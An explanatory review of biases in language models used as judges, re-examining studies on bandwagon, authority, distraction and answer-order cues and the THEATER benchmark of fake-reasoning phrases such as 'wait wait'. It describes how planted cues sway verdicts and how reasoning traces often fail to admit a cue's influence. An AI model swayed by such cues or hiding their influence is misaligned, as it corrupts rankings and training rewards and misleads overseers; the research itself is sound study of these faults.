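# Biases of reasoning models used as judges

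## Model judges and the biases known before 2025

A model judge is a language model that grades other models' answers, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". They use model judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and many chatbot tasks, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, have no answer key that a program could check answers against. The judge receives a prompt with instructions, a question and one or more answers, and returns a verdict.

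*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described two verdict formats that most later work uses. In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two answers to one question and names the better one or declares a tie. In scoring, it sees a single answer and gives it a number, say from 1 to 10. Either prompt can also include a reference solution. Some studies of judging add multiple choice, where the judge picks one option from a list. This format is closer to answering questions than to grading answers, but the correct option is not in dispute.

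The same distinction separates two kinds of test. In a preference task, the judge chooses between two answers, and its choice counts as right if it matches the preference label, which records the answer a grader marked as better. A factual task is a multiple-choice question with one correct option.

Developers use judges' verdicts to rank models on benchmarks and leaderboards, and as a reward signal in training. A biased judge distorts a leaderboard, but its use in training is more worrying because the model learns to produce whatever the judge favours. Reward models do a similar job, but *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that they score each answer separately and the higher score wins, so neither answer can affect the other's score.

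Until late 2024, nearly all judges were standard models, such as GPT-4o, which begin their answer immediately. A prompt can ask a standard model to explain its reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o1, is trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer without being asked, often with false starts and corrections, so a reasoning judge may produce pages of text before its verdict.

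### Findings from 2023 and 2024

Zheng and colleagues built MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on writing, maths, coding and other subjects, and compared model verdicts with those of 58 expert-level human graders. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. This result gave model judges credibility, but the same paper also documented their faults.

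The best-known bias is position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because of its place in the list. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. Claude-v1 mostly picked whichever answer came first, partly because of a bias toward the label "Assistant A". Its consistency rose to 56.2% when the experimenters renamed the assistants. This was a hard test, since even people could not always tell the answers apart.

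"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) tested for verbosity bias, the tendency to favour longer answers, by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. The paper also tested for self-preference. Compared with human graders, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The data were too limited to determine whether the models have a self-preference bias.

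Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, tested the effect of answer order by having model judges compare Vicuna-13B's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions in both orders. Reversing the order changed 46.3% of the verdicts with GPT-4 as judge and 82.5% with ChatGPT as judge, although the prompt said that order should not affect the verdict. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna-13B won 2.5% of the contests when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. When the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with those of Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, the share of verdicts that changed fell to 5.0% for GPT-4 and 52.5% for ChatGPT. Order seems to matter most when the two answers are close in quality.

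*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether judges are biased by misleading text added to the prompt, as well as by features of the answers such as order and length. In its benchmark, CoBBLEr, 16 models judged one another's answers to 50 questions and were tested for six biases. About 40% of comparisons showed signs of bias.

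One of their tests added a bandwagon cue, a claim that most people prefer a given answer ("85% believe that System Star is better"). Another added a distraction cue, an irrelevant remark about one of the answers or its author ("System Star likes to eat oranges and apples"). Ten of the 16 models sided with the invented majority in more than 70% of comparisons, where a judge picking at random would have scored 25%. ChatGPT did so in 86% of comparisons and GPT-4 in none. The distraction cue influenced fewer models. ChatGPT scored 6% and GPT-4 again scored zero, but Vicuna-13B scored 78%. Crowd workers followed the majority 47% of the time and the distraction 35%. Some of the low model scores mean little, because a few models, including the original LLaMA, rarely returned a valid verdict.

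An authority cue is a made-up expert endorsement or citation attached to an answer. Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues compared human and model judges in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) and found that fabricated references could make the models' verdicts less accurate.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied position bias on a much larger scale, with over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 tasks. Position bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers, which fits the Alpaca result, and only weakly on the length of the texts. The measure of the quality gap is slightly circular, though. It is the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, and a verdict that changes with the order of the answers counts as half a win, so a judge that keeps reversing its verdicts on two models automatically pushes the measured gap towards zero. The general finding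 probably still holds, because Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different measure. GPT-4's agreement with human graders rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two models being compared widened.

Position bias has persisted since the judges of 2023. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, and on MT-bench the first answer's win rate differed from an even split by between 0.2 and 19.2 percentage points, depending on the judge. Verbosity bias had almost disappeared, with correlations between length and verdict below 0.011 for every judge, though measuring a correlation is a weaker test than deliberately padding answers. Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points off an even split in that study, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a collection of text summaries,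 it chose whichever summary came second, in both orders, in 794 of the 908 comparisons where order affected its verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no position bias on the same summaries.

### Measuring the effect of a cue

The April 2025 study took its method from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024). That paper's framework, CALM, covers twelve biases and does not need human graders. The judge rules on an original prompt, then on a copy with one change that doesn't affect which answer is better, and the experimenters compare the verdicts. For the bandwagon and distraction cues, they added a sentence to the instructions ("90% believe that R1 is better", or a remark about an assistant's love of pasta). For the authority cue, they had GPT-4-Turbo invent a book reference, a web address or a famous quotation and inserted it into an answer.

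Two numbers summarise such a test. Let $D$ be the set of questions, $y_i$ the judge's verdict on question $i$ without the cue, $\hat{y}_i$ its verdict with the cue, and $y_i^*$ the correct or recorded answer. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \mathbb{I}(y_i = y_i^*), \qquad \text{Robustness rate} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \mathbb{I}(y_i = \hat{y}_i).$$

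Accuracy with the cue is the same sum with $\hat{y}_i$ in place of $y_i$. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same, whether or not they are correct.

The two can come apart. Here are ten invented pairwise verdicts:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B | A | A | B | B | A | B | A | B |
| Verdict without cue | A | B | A | A | B | B | A | A | B | A |
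| Verdict with cue | B | A | A | A | B | B | A | B | A | A |

Without the cue, the judge gets questions 1 to 7 of ten right, an accuracy of 0.7. With the cue, it gets questions 3 to 9 right, so its accuracy is still 0.7. Accuracy alone hides the cue's effect because the two verdicts that became wrong (questions 1 and 2) are offset by the two that became right (questions 8 and 9). The robustness rate is 0.6 because four of the ten verdicts flipped.

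If a cue turns a share $a$ of all verdicts from right to wrong and a share $b$ from wrong to right, accuracy changes by $b - a$, while the robustness rate in a two-way choice is $1 - a - b$. The robustness rate therefore cannot exceed 1 minus the size of the change in accuracy, and it can be far lower. With ten options, the judge can also lose robustness by moving from one wrong option to another, which does not change accuracy.

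The 0.6 may not be due entirely to the cue. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Ye and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, as did Wang, Lou and colleagues in their April 2025 study, *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. At that setting, a judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. If it picks answer A with probability $p$, two independent runs agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For $p = 0.9$, a fairly firm preference, that is 0.82, so the judge would have a robustness rate of 82% even against a cue with no effect.

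A model judge can give different verdicts when asked the same question repeatedly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) put 29 pairwise questions to two small OpenAI models 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. That figure probably overstates how much verdicts vary by chance alone, because the answer order varied at random between trials and the answers were close in quality. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

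The remedy is to ask the same question again without any cue, as a comparison, and count how many verdicts stay the same. Ye and colleagues did this and called the result the consistency rate. The consistency and robustness rates on their preference data are as follows.

| Judge | Same prompt again | Bandwagon cue | Authority cue | Distraction cue | Order changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.906 | 0.688 | 0.662 | 0.713 | 0.566 |
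| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.856 | 0.638 | 0.846 | 0.729 | 0.818 |
| GPT-4o | 0.925 | 0.791 | 0.787 | 0.790 | 0.776 |
| GLM-4 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.796 | 0.814 | 0.781 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.915 | 0.610 | 0.865 | 0.878 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.904 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.785 | 0.760 |

GPT-4-Turbo had a robustness rate of 0.846 on the authority test, meaning it changed about 15% of its verdicts when fake citations were added. It also changed 14% of its verdicts when nothing was added, so this result shows no sign that the citations swayed it. With the bandwagon cue, every judge's robustness rate was between 13 and 31 points below its own consistency rate, far more than chance would produce. The smaller gaps are less certain because Ye and colleagues ran the bandwagon and authority tests on only 150 questions, which leaves a standard error of about three points on each figure.

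The consistency rate on the factual data was between 0.970 and 0.999, so there was little noise to subtract. But those questions paired a good answer with a deliberately worse one, and a judge that is partly guessing among ten options could be much less consistent.

### Would reasoning help?

By early 2025, it was reasonable to expect that reasoning would make judges less biased. A language model writes its text in order, so a verdict that comes first cannot draw on the explanation that follows. When Wang and colleagues asked for the explanation before the scores in their 2023 study of answer order, accuracy against human labels rose from 44.4% to 52.6% for ChatGPT and from 52.7% to 56.5% for GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4 to solve each maths problem itself before grading, which cut its failures from 14 in 20 to 6 in 20. In CALM, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 7% for GLM-4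 but only 0.7% for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo could also identify biasing cues when asked to look for them, catching the bandwagon and distraction cues every time and the authority cue in 84% of cases. A model able to check its own work might notice these cues without being asked.

Most of this evidence concerns accuracy on clean prompts, not resistance to a cue. There were also signs that reasoning could make judging worse. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve the maths problems itself, it often repeated the mistakes in the answers it was grading. More reasoning gave those errors more chances to enter its solution. Ye and colleagues found judges whose explanations gave a fake citation as a reason for preferring an answer, so a written rationale can let a cue influence the verdict as well as expose it. In March 2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reported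 mixed results on answer order. Leaving out the chain of thought reduced the most extreme cases of position bias in pairwise judging, while intermediate reasoning seemed to help in harder settings. Safety researchers had meanwhile begun to argue that long chains of thought give an attacker more places to interfere.

All of these results came from standard models prompted to reason. Nobody had yet tested whether a model trained to reason at length would use the extra text to discount a claimed majority opinion or to justify agreeing with it.

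## The April 2025 study: claimed majorities, cited experts and irrelevant remarks

In April 2025, Wang and colleagues gave reasoning models and standard models the same judging tasks, with cues that earlier work had tried only on standard models. Two of the five judges were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller R1-70b, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's reasoning. The other three, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, were standard models. The abstract also names OpenAI's o1, but the study did not test it.

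These models form two pairs, R1 with V3 and R1-70b with Llama 3.3. Each pair has a reasoning model and a standard model from the same base. If reasoning makes a judge less susceptible to a cue, the cue should reduce R1's accuracy less than V3's, and R1-70b's less than Llama 3.3's. GPT-4o has no matching reasoning model and serves only as a reference point. The pairs compare long reasoning with almost none, because the printed prompt for preference tasks includes the instruction "respond only with just the letter". A difference within a pair could therefore come simply from writing out reasoning, which a model can do without special training.

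The study tested each judge on eight sets of 100 questions. Four were preference sets from public datasets for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Emerton-DPO mixes many kinds of task, Orca-DPO has tutor-style answers to academic questions, Py-DPO has Python code, and Truthy-DPO tests factual accuracy. The other four were factual sets of maths, chemistry, history and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with ten options per question. The researchers ran each test three times and averaged the results.

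The study describes the preference labels as human, which is wrong for at least three of the four datasets. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists Py-DPO and Truthy-DPO among the datasets labelled by AI. *Preference Packing* (2026) notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 helped produce the answer pairs for Orca-DPO. According to *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools, the GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 answer was simply assumed to be the better one in the original dataset. Emerton-DPO's full name ends in "Pairs-Judge", which suggests that a model judge labelled it too.

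Accuracy here means agreement with the dataset's original labels, many of which are debatable. When Argilla had GPT-4-Turbo re-rate all 12,859 Orca pairs, it preferred the answer labeled as rejected in about 2,000 and called about 4,000 a tie. A judge that guessed on the ties and agreed with GPT-4-Turbo on the rest would match the original labels about 69% of the time. The five judges averaged 72% on Orca-DPO without a cue, so many of their errors may be reasonable disagreements. Many of the pairs are also close enough that a small cue can decide the verdict.

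### Claimed majorities

For the bandwagon cue, the researchers added a sentence such as "90% of people believe option A is better", always in favour of the wrong answer. The table below gives the mean change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the bandwagon and authority cues over the four datasets of each kind.

| Judge | Bandwagon, preference | Bandwagon, factual | Authority, preference | Authority, factual |
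|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (reasoning) | −20.5 | −2.3 | +2.5 | −11.3 |
| V3 (standard) | −32.5 | −3.3 | −0.3 | −22.0 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | −27.8 | −3.0 | +3.0 | −19.8 |
| Llama 3.3 (standard) | −36.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −13.8 |
| GPT-4o (standard) | −7.3 | −1.0 | +5.3 | −6.5 |

Wang and colleagues write that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable" to the bandwagon cue, citing R1's fall from 73% to 37% on Emerton-DPO, but their own results suggest the opposite. V3 fell further on the same questions, from 70% to 25%, and R1 lost less than V3 on all four preference datasets. R1-70b lost less than Llama on three of the four. Elsewhere they call the two kinds of model similarly resilient on preference tasks. The group averages are similar (a loss of 24 points for reasoning models and 25 for standard ones), but only because GPT-4o was so resilient.

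The Llama pair is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek pair. R1-70b started with lower accuracy than Llama, so it had fewer correct verdicts to lose, and with the cue present the two were only 2.5 points apart, at 39.8% and 37.3%. R1 finished 11 points above V3 but still averaged only 50% with the cue, the same as a coin flip. GPT-4o, a standard model, was the most resistant judge in the study, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that reasoning makes judges more resistant.

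The paper prints one reasoning trace for this cue. The judge compares two answers about what a character called Corelli loves, and both contain the same facts. It starts by looking for the more complete answer, then writes "I notice 90% preferred Answer A, suggesting I'm missing something", and finds merits in answer A. Wang and colleagues interpret this as conformity under an illusion of independent judgement. But the two answers are nearly tied, and a judge with no other grounds for choosing might sensibly treat a majority as weak evidence. On the factual tasks, where nine of the ten options are wrong, the cue had little measured effect.

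### Cited experts

The authority cue also supported the wrong answer. On preference tasks it did not clearly lower accuracy, and mean accuracy on Emerton-DPO rose by 8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a citation prompts the judge to check the answer more carefully.

Some of that rise probably comes from an unusually low starting point. GPT-4o's accuracy on Emerton-DPO rose from 66% to 80%, but in the study's three other tests on this dataset it was already between 76% and 80% without a cue. R1's rise from 68% to 81% is harder to explain this way. The average robustness rate across judges was between 0.86 and 0.92 on the four datasets. This is close to the consistency rates that Ye and colleagues measured on largely the same data, so the citations may have had no effect.

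On factual tasks, all five judges lost accuracy and the matched pairs disagree. R1 lost about half as much as V3, but R1-70b lost 6 points more than Llama, a gap small enough to be chance. The subjects explain more than the averages do:

| Subject | R1 without cue | R1 change | V3 without cue | V3 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 94% | −3 | 60% | −27 |
| Chemistry | 91% | −13 | 51% | −31 |
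| History | 69% | −17 | 67% | −18 |
| Psychology | 82% | −12 | 78% | −12 |

R1's whole advantage over V3 comes from maths and chemistry, where R1 could usually work out the answer and V3 often could not. In history and psychology, the two models were about equally accurate without the cue, and the cue lowered their accuracy by about the same amount. So reasoning seems to have helped R1 because it could work out the answer itself, and there is little sign that reasoning made it more resistant to experts in general. R1-70b doesn't fully fit this explanation, since it beat Llama by 16 points in maths without the cue, yet the cue lowered its accuracy more than Llama's.

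Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist authority on preference tasks and defer to it on factual ones, but the wording of the cues may explain the difference. In the printed preference example, a book reference follows one answer ("From 'Principles of Information Verification', Oxford University Press"), which only lends that answer some prestige. In the factual example, the prompt cites "Professor Johnson, a renowned history expert at Harvard University" and gives the professor's choice as the answer, which tells the judge what to pick. A fair comparison would use the same wording in both kinds of task.

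The factual example comes with a trace from R1. The question is about the long-term effects of emancipating Russia's serfs, although the paper's text calls it a chemistry question. R1 finds evidence against the professor's option, notes the conflict, and chooses that option anyway because a professor backed it. One trace cannot show how often R1's traces give this reason for a choice.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured how often models admit that a cited expert changed their answer, using exam questions rather than grading tasks. They added a line such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" and kept the cases where the model switched to the professor's option. A second model then checked whether the reasoning admitted that the professor had changed the answer, and merely repeating the line did not count. R1 admitted it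 in 59% of the switched answers and V3 in 7%, although the prompt asked both to think step by step. Two other reasoning models scored 47% and 68%, and no standard model scored above 13%.

The trace of R1 deferring to Professor Johnson is therefore typical of a modest majority of cases. An auditor checking the reasoning for this cue would miss about four in ten of R1's switched answers and more than nine in ten of V3's. R1's reasoning identified other cues as an influence less often, at 34% for a long argument for one option and 25% for a black square marking the answer. When a user objected and asked "Are you sure?", the models' reasoning rarely, if ever, identified the objection as an influence. Chua and Evans also found that models switched answers 1% to 5% of the time without any real cause, compared with roughly 10% to 30% for reasoning models given a cue, so a few of the switches not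 attributed to the professor may have been unrelated to the cue.

### Irrelevant remarks

The distraction cue was a sentence such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend". Wang and colleagues ran this test twice, once with the remark about the right answer and once with it about the wrong one. This is a better design than the one for the first two cues, because comparing the two versions shows the cue's effect without relying on the score from a separate cue-free run. The results for Emerton-DPO, where the effect was largest, were:

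| Judge | No remark | Remark about right answer | Remark about wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 68% | 56% | 82% | 26 |
| V3 | 70% | 40% | 90% | 50 |
| R1-70b | 78% | 74% | 71% | −3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 80% | 60% | 87% | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 56% | 89% | 33 |

The paper reports R1's fall from 68% to 56% as an 18% decrease, which is a relative figure; the fall is 12 percentage points. Both reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts, and here the difference is as clear in the Llama pair as in the DeepSeek pair. They also did better on Orca-DPO when the remark was about the right answer. V3 lost 20 points and R1 lost 6, while Llama lost 16 and R1-70b lost 1. On factual tasks, R1's accuracy never changed by more than 4 points.

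Four of the five judges chose an answer less often when a remark said it "will go hiking". The answer lost votes whether it was right or wrong, so the remark raised accuracy when it was about a wrong answer. Koo and colleagues had counted a judge as distracted mainly when it preferred the system mentioned in the remark, so their measure could have scored this behaviour as resistance to distraction.

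The trace that Wang and colleagues give for this cue doesn't fit the pattern. They use it to illustrate how a remark about the right answer confuses R1, but the remark is about the answer labelled wrong, and R1 chooses that answer. Both answers correctly put a pear in a red suitcase, so this is another near tie.

### How reliable the numbers are

With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100} \approx 0.046$, so a 95% interval extends about 9 percentage points either way. Averaging three runs reduces the error from randomness in the judge's output, but it doesn't reduce the error from sampling the questions if every run uses the same 100.

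A change in accuracy on the same $n$ questions has its own standard error. With $a$ and $b$ again the shares of verdicts that turn wrong and turn right, it is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{a + b - (b-a)^2}{n}}.$$

With the bandwagon cue on Emerton-DPO, R1's accuracy fell by 36 points and its robustness rate was 0.62, so about 37 verdicts went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right. The standard error of that drop is 5 points, so the 9-point gap between R1 and V3 on that dataset could be due to chance. Averaged over all four preference datasets, the gap is 12 points with a standard error of about 3, which is unlikely to be due to chance. For R1-70b and Llama, the average gap is a little over twice its standard error.

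Sampling error doesn't explain all the odd results. Each test has its own cue-free run, and R1's score on chemistry without a cue was 76% in the bandwagon test, 91% in the authority test, 92% in the answer-order test and 95% in the distraction test. Something must have differed between these runs other than the questions' subject. With the bandwagon cue, R1 scored 81%, which is 5 points above that test's baseline but at least 10 points below the other three. R1-70b scored between 71% and 75% on psychology without a cue in three tests and 9% in the fourth, about what random guessing among ten options would give.

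Some of the bandwagon figures are probably mistakes. For both reasoning models, the history figures are all identical to the psychology figures, which suggests a copying error. Llama's robustness rates of 0.77 on Py-DPO and 0.81 on Truthy-DPO are too high to be consistent with its drops in accuracy, which were 30 and 28 points respectively.

The robustness rates on hard factual questions are also very noisy. GPT-4o's rate on chemistry was between 0.37 and 0.42 with the bandwagon cue, the authority cue and both versions of the distraction cue, while its accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points. Since GPT-4o changed about 60% of its verdicts with each of these cues, it was probably guessing on many questions. The study did not run the questions a second time without a cue, which would have measured how often verdicts change by chance.

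### Three remedies

Wang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. The first was a warning that told the judge to reach its own judgment before considering popular opinion, to check experts' claims, to give every position equal attention and to ignore irrelevant details. The second was a self-reflection prompt, which asked the judge to check its reasoning for bias and correct any it found, without naming specific biases. The third was five worked examples for each cue, each with a question, a misleading cue, the correct answer and an explanation of why the cue should not count.

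They tested these on Truthy-DPO and chemistry, which they describe as the most vulnerable dataset of each kind. For the bandwagon cue that is the wrong way round, since Truthy-DPO had the smallest average loss of the four preference datasets (17 points, against 38 for Emerton-DPO). Mean accuracy across the five judges was:

| Test | No cue | Cue | Cue and warning | Cue and self-reflection | Cue and worked examples |
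|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon, Truthy-DPO | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Bandwagon, chemistry | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Authority, Truthy-DPO | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Authority, chemistry | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The warning removed the bandwagon effect on Truthy-DPO and most of the authority effect on chemistry, with almost no downside. Self-reflection recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost to the bandwagon cue on Truthy-DPO and all of the accuracy lost to the authority cue on chemistry. It also raised accuracy by 8 points on chemistry with the bandwagon cue, but that gain can't be a reduction in bias, at least on these averages, because the cue had not lowered accuracy there.

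Worked examples look like the strongest remedy, but their gains are suspiciously large. On Truthy-DPO, they raised accuracy with the bandwagon cue to 0.74, ten points above the score with no cue, and they had a similar effect with the authority cue. Removing the cue's influence entirely would only bring accuracy back to 0.64. The cue always marked the wrong answer, both in the test and in the printed examples, so the judges may have learned to choose the other answer, which in a two-way choice is the right one. Five examples might also improve judging in general, but worked examples for answer order, where no sentence marks the wrong answer, lowered accuracy on Truthy-DPO by 5 points.

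In the distraction test, the remark was about the right answer half the time, so the results can show whether a bias was really corrected. Without worked examples, Llama scored 45% on Truthy-DPO when the remark was about the right answer and 73% when it was about the wrong one. With worked examples, it scored 59% and 58%, so the effect of the remark almost disappeared while average accuracy hardly changed. Attaching the bandwagon and authority cues to the right answer in half the questions would show whether the judges had learned to ignore those cues or to choose the other answer.

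On chemistry with the bandwagon cue, worked examples raised the average score by 4 points, but only because Llama rose from 43% to 81%. The other four judges lost 5 points on average. Llama scored 35% without a cue, and ruling out one of ten options could not raise that to 81%, so the 81% may be another error.

Wang and colleagues also claim that self-reflection works particularly well for reasoning models. Over the four tests in the table, it raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 points for reasoning models and 8.0 for standard models, which is no real difference. In the matched pairs, R1 gained more than V3 (6.3 points against 5.5), but R1-70b gained less than Llama (11.3 against 16.3). The claim gets even less support from a follow-up by much of the same team, *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which tested phrases and passages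 that imitate reasoning. It found that self-reflection sometimes lowered reasoning models' accuracy on preference tasks by 8%.

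## Answer order and phrases that imitate reflection

In April 2025, Wang and colleagues also compared each judge's accuracy when the right answer came first and when it came second. They conclude that reasoning models favour the later answer. In the table, the lean is the second accuracy minus the first, in percentage points, so a positive number means a preference for the later answer.

| Judge | Emerton-DPO, right answer first | Emerton-DPO, right answer second | Lean | Mean lean, four preference datasets |
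|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (reasoning) | 60% | 85% | +25 | +11.0 |
| V3 (standard) | 39% | 93% | +54 | +34.5 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 61% | 72% | +11 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (standard) | 90% | 65% | −25 | about −9 |
| GPT-4o (standard) | 84% | 70% | −14 | −4.3 |

If a judge's accuracy is $A_1$ with the right answer first and $A_2$ with it second, then over both orders it picks the second answer in a share

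$$\frac{(1 - A_1) + A_2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_2 - A_1}{2}$$

of its verdicts. On Emerton-DPO, V3 picked the second answer 77% of the time and R1 62.5%.

V3, a standard model, leans toward later answers three times as much as R1. Wang and colleagues say V3 shows "a similar pattern", which understates its lean. The preference for later answers looks more like a DeepSeek trait than an effect of reasoning, and in both matched pairs the reasoning model had the smaller lean. The best evidence for their view that reasoning causes the preference is the Llama pair, where Llama leaned toward the first answer and R1-70b slightly toward the second. But R1-70b was trained on R1's output and could have picked up the preference that way, and its 5-point lean is only about twice the standard error.

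On the ten-option factual questions, the judges on average favoured the first option. Moving the right option from first to last lowered their mean accuracy by 10 points in maths, 8 in chemistry, 3 in history and 4 in psychology. V3 had strongly preferred the second of two answers, but here it favoured the first of ten, losing between 7 and 20 points when the right option moved to last. R1's accuracy hardly changed. In chemistry it scored 92% with the right option first and 91% with it last, though the order should matter little to a judge that can solve the problem.

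The prompt remedies did little to reduce the effect of answer order. On Truthy-DPO, mean accuracy was 70% with the right answer first and 74% with it second. With the self-reflection prompt, these became 69% and 78%, so the gap grew from 4 points to 9. The worked example printed in the paper contains an instruction to pay special attention to the first option, so it teaches the judge to ignore a bad instruction, which is a different problem from position bias.

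### The "wait" test

Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models treat the earlier part of a prompt as reasoning and the later part as the conclusion, because their training examples start with long deliberation and end with an answer. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers of each preference question. They report that the phrase pushed verdicts towards the later answer, an effect they call "superficial reflection bias". They show these results only for DeepSeek models.

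The explanation fits the order results badly. If later text reads as a conclusion, the tenth of ten options should be the most attractive, but it was the least attractive of the positions tested. R1 should also lean further than V3. Wang and colleagues attribute V3's behaviour to training data that the DeepSeek models share, which is possible but removes the link to reasoning. Llama and GPT-4o would have made a better test, because both leaned towards the first answer, and a phrase that reversed that lean would have been hard to explain in another way.

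### THEATER

Wang and colleagues pursued the idea in the follow-up, first released in July 2025 and later extended to 17 models, ten of them reasoning models. Their benchmark, THEATER, uses the same eight datasets but cuts the factual questions to two options. Three of its six cues are short phrases between the answers: "wait wait", "Let me think" and "However, on the second thought". The other three are passages after both answers that argue for the wrong one. "Shallow reasoning" is a brief assertion, "deep reasoning" is a flawed argument in several steps, and "fake reflection" is a change of mind in favour of the wrong answer.

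The follow-up concludes that reasoning models are more vulnerable than standard ones, a paradox of "more thinking, less robust". The version listed at the NeurIPS 2025 conference puts the claim in its title, *Reasoning Models Can be Easily Hacked by Fake Reasoning Bias*. THEATER's own averages point the other way. These are the mean falls in accuracy, in percentage points, worked out from the accuracies for each dataset:

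| Phrase between the answers | Standard, preference | Reasoning, preference | Standard, factual | Reasoning, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wait wait" | 6.8 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| "Let me think" | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "However, on the second thought" | 8.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.3 |

Standard models lost more accuracy than reasoning models in every case. They also started about 5 points higher on the preference tasks and so had more to lose, but their relative loss was still larger (about 10% against 7%). The study's own row of average drops doesn't match the accuracies above it, but even in that row, reasoning models lose more on only one of the eight datasets, and by one point.

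The claim rests mainly on robustness rates, which were 3 to 10 points lower for reasoning models on every dataset. But the wrong answer always came second in these tests, so a pull towards the later answer could only turn right verdicts into wrong ones. On the preference tasks, the reasoning models changed about 25% of their verdicts for a net loss of 5 points, so roughly 10% of verdicts went from wrong to right, compared with about 6% for standard models. Those changes run against a pull towards the second answer, but chance variation at a temperature of 0.7 can explain them. As in April, the researchers did not measure this variation by rerunning the questions without a cue.

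THEATER's opening experiment put "let me think" into 100 history questions. Accuracy rose by 4 points for R1 and 3 for V3, but fell by 10 for o1-mini, 6 for o1, and 5 and 6 for the two smallest R1 models. The smallest was close to guessing even without the phrase, with 53% accuracy on these two-option questions, so its low robustness rate of 0.62 is weak evidence of the phrase's effect. The study gives o1 a robustness rate of 0.96, which is impossible if its accuracy fell by 6 points.

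On Truthy-DPO, the scores of individual judges in the matched pairs differ greatly from the headline result. With a phrase present, R1 scored 67% and V3 34%, averaged over the three phrases. The R1 model with 32 billion parameters scored 65% and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, 74%, while the standard Qwen2.5-32B scored 47%. OpenAI's models are an exception, with o1 at 62% and GPT-4o at 71%. In the April order test, with the right answer first and no phrase, R1 had scored 73% on this dataset, and V3 had scored 59% in one table and 69% in another. V3 fell much further than R1 on either figure, though the runs come from two studies and may not be fully comparable.

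There are two reasons to treat these scores with caution. First, they average 67% to 69% for the reasoning models, but the study's dataset averages for the same condition are 56% to 58%. Second, with a phrase present, o1-mini was right on 97% to 99% of the Truthy-DPO questions, while no other judge exceeded 78%. The right answer always came first, so o1-mini must have chosen the first answer almost every time.

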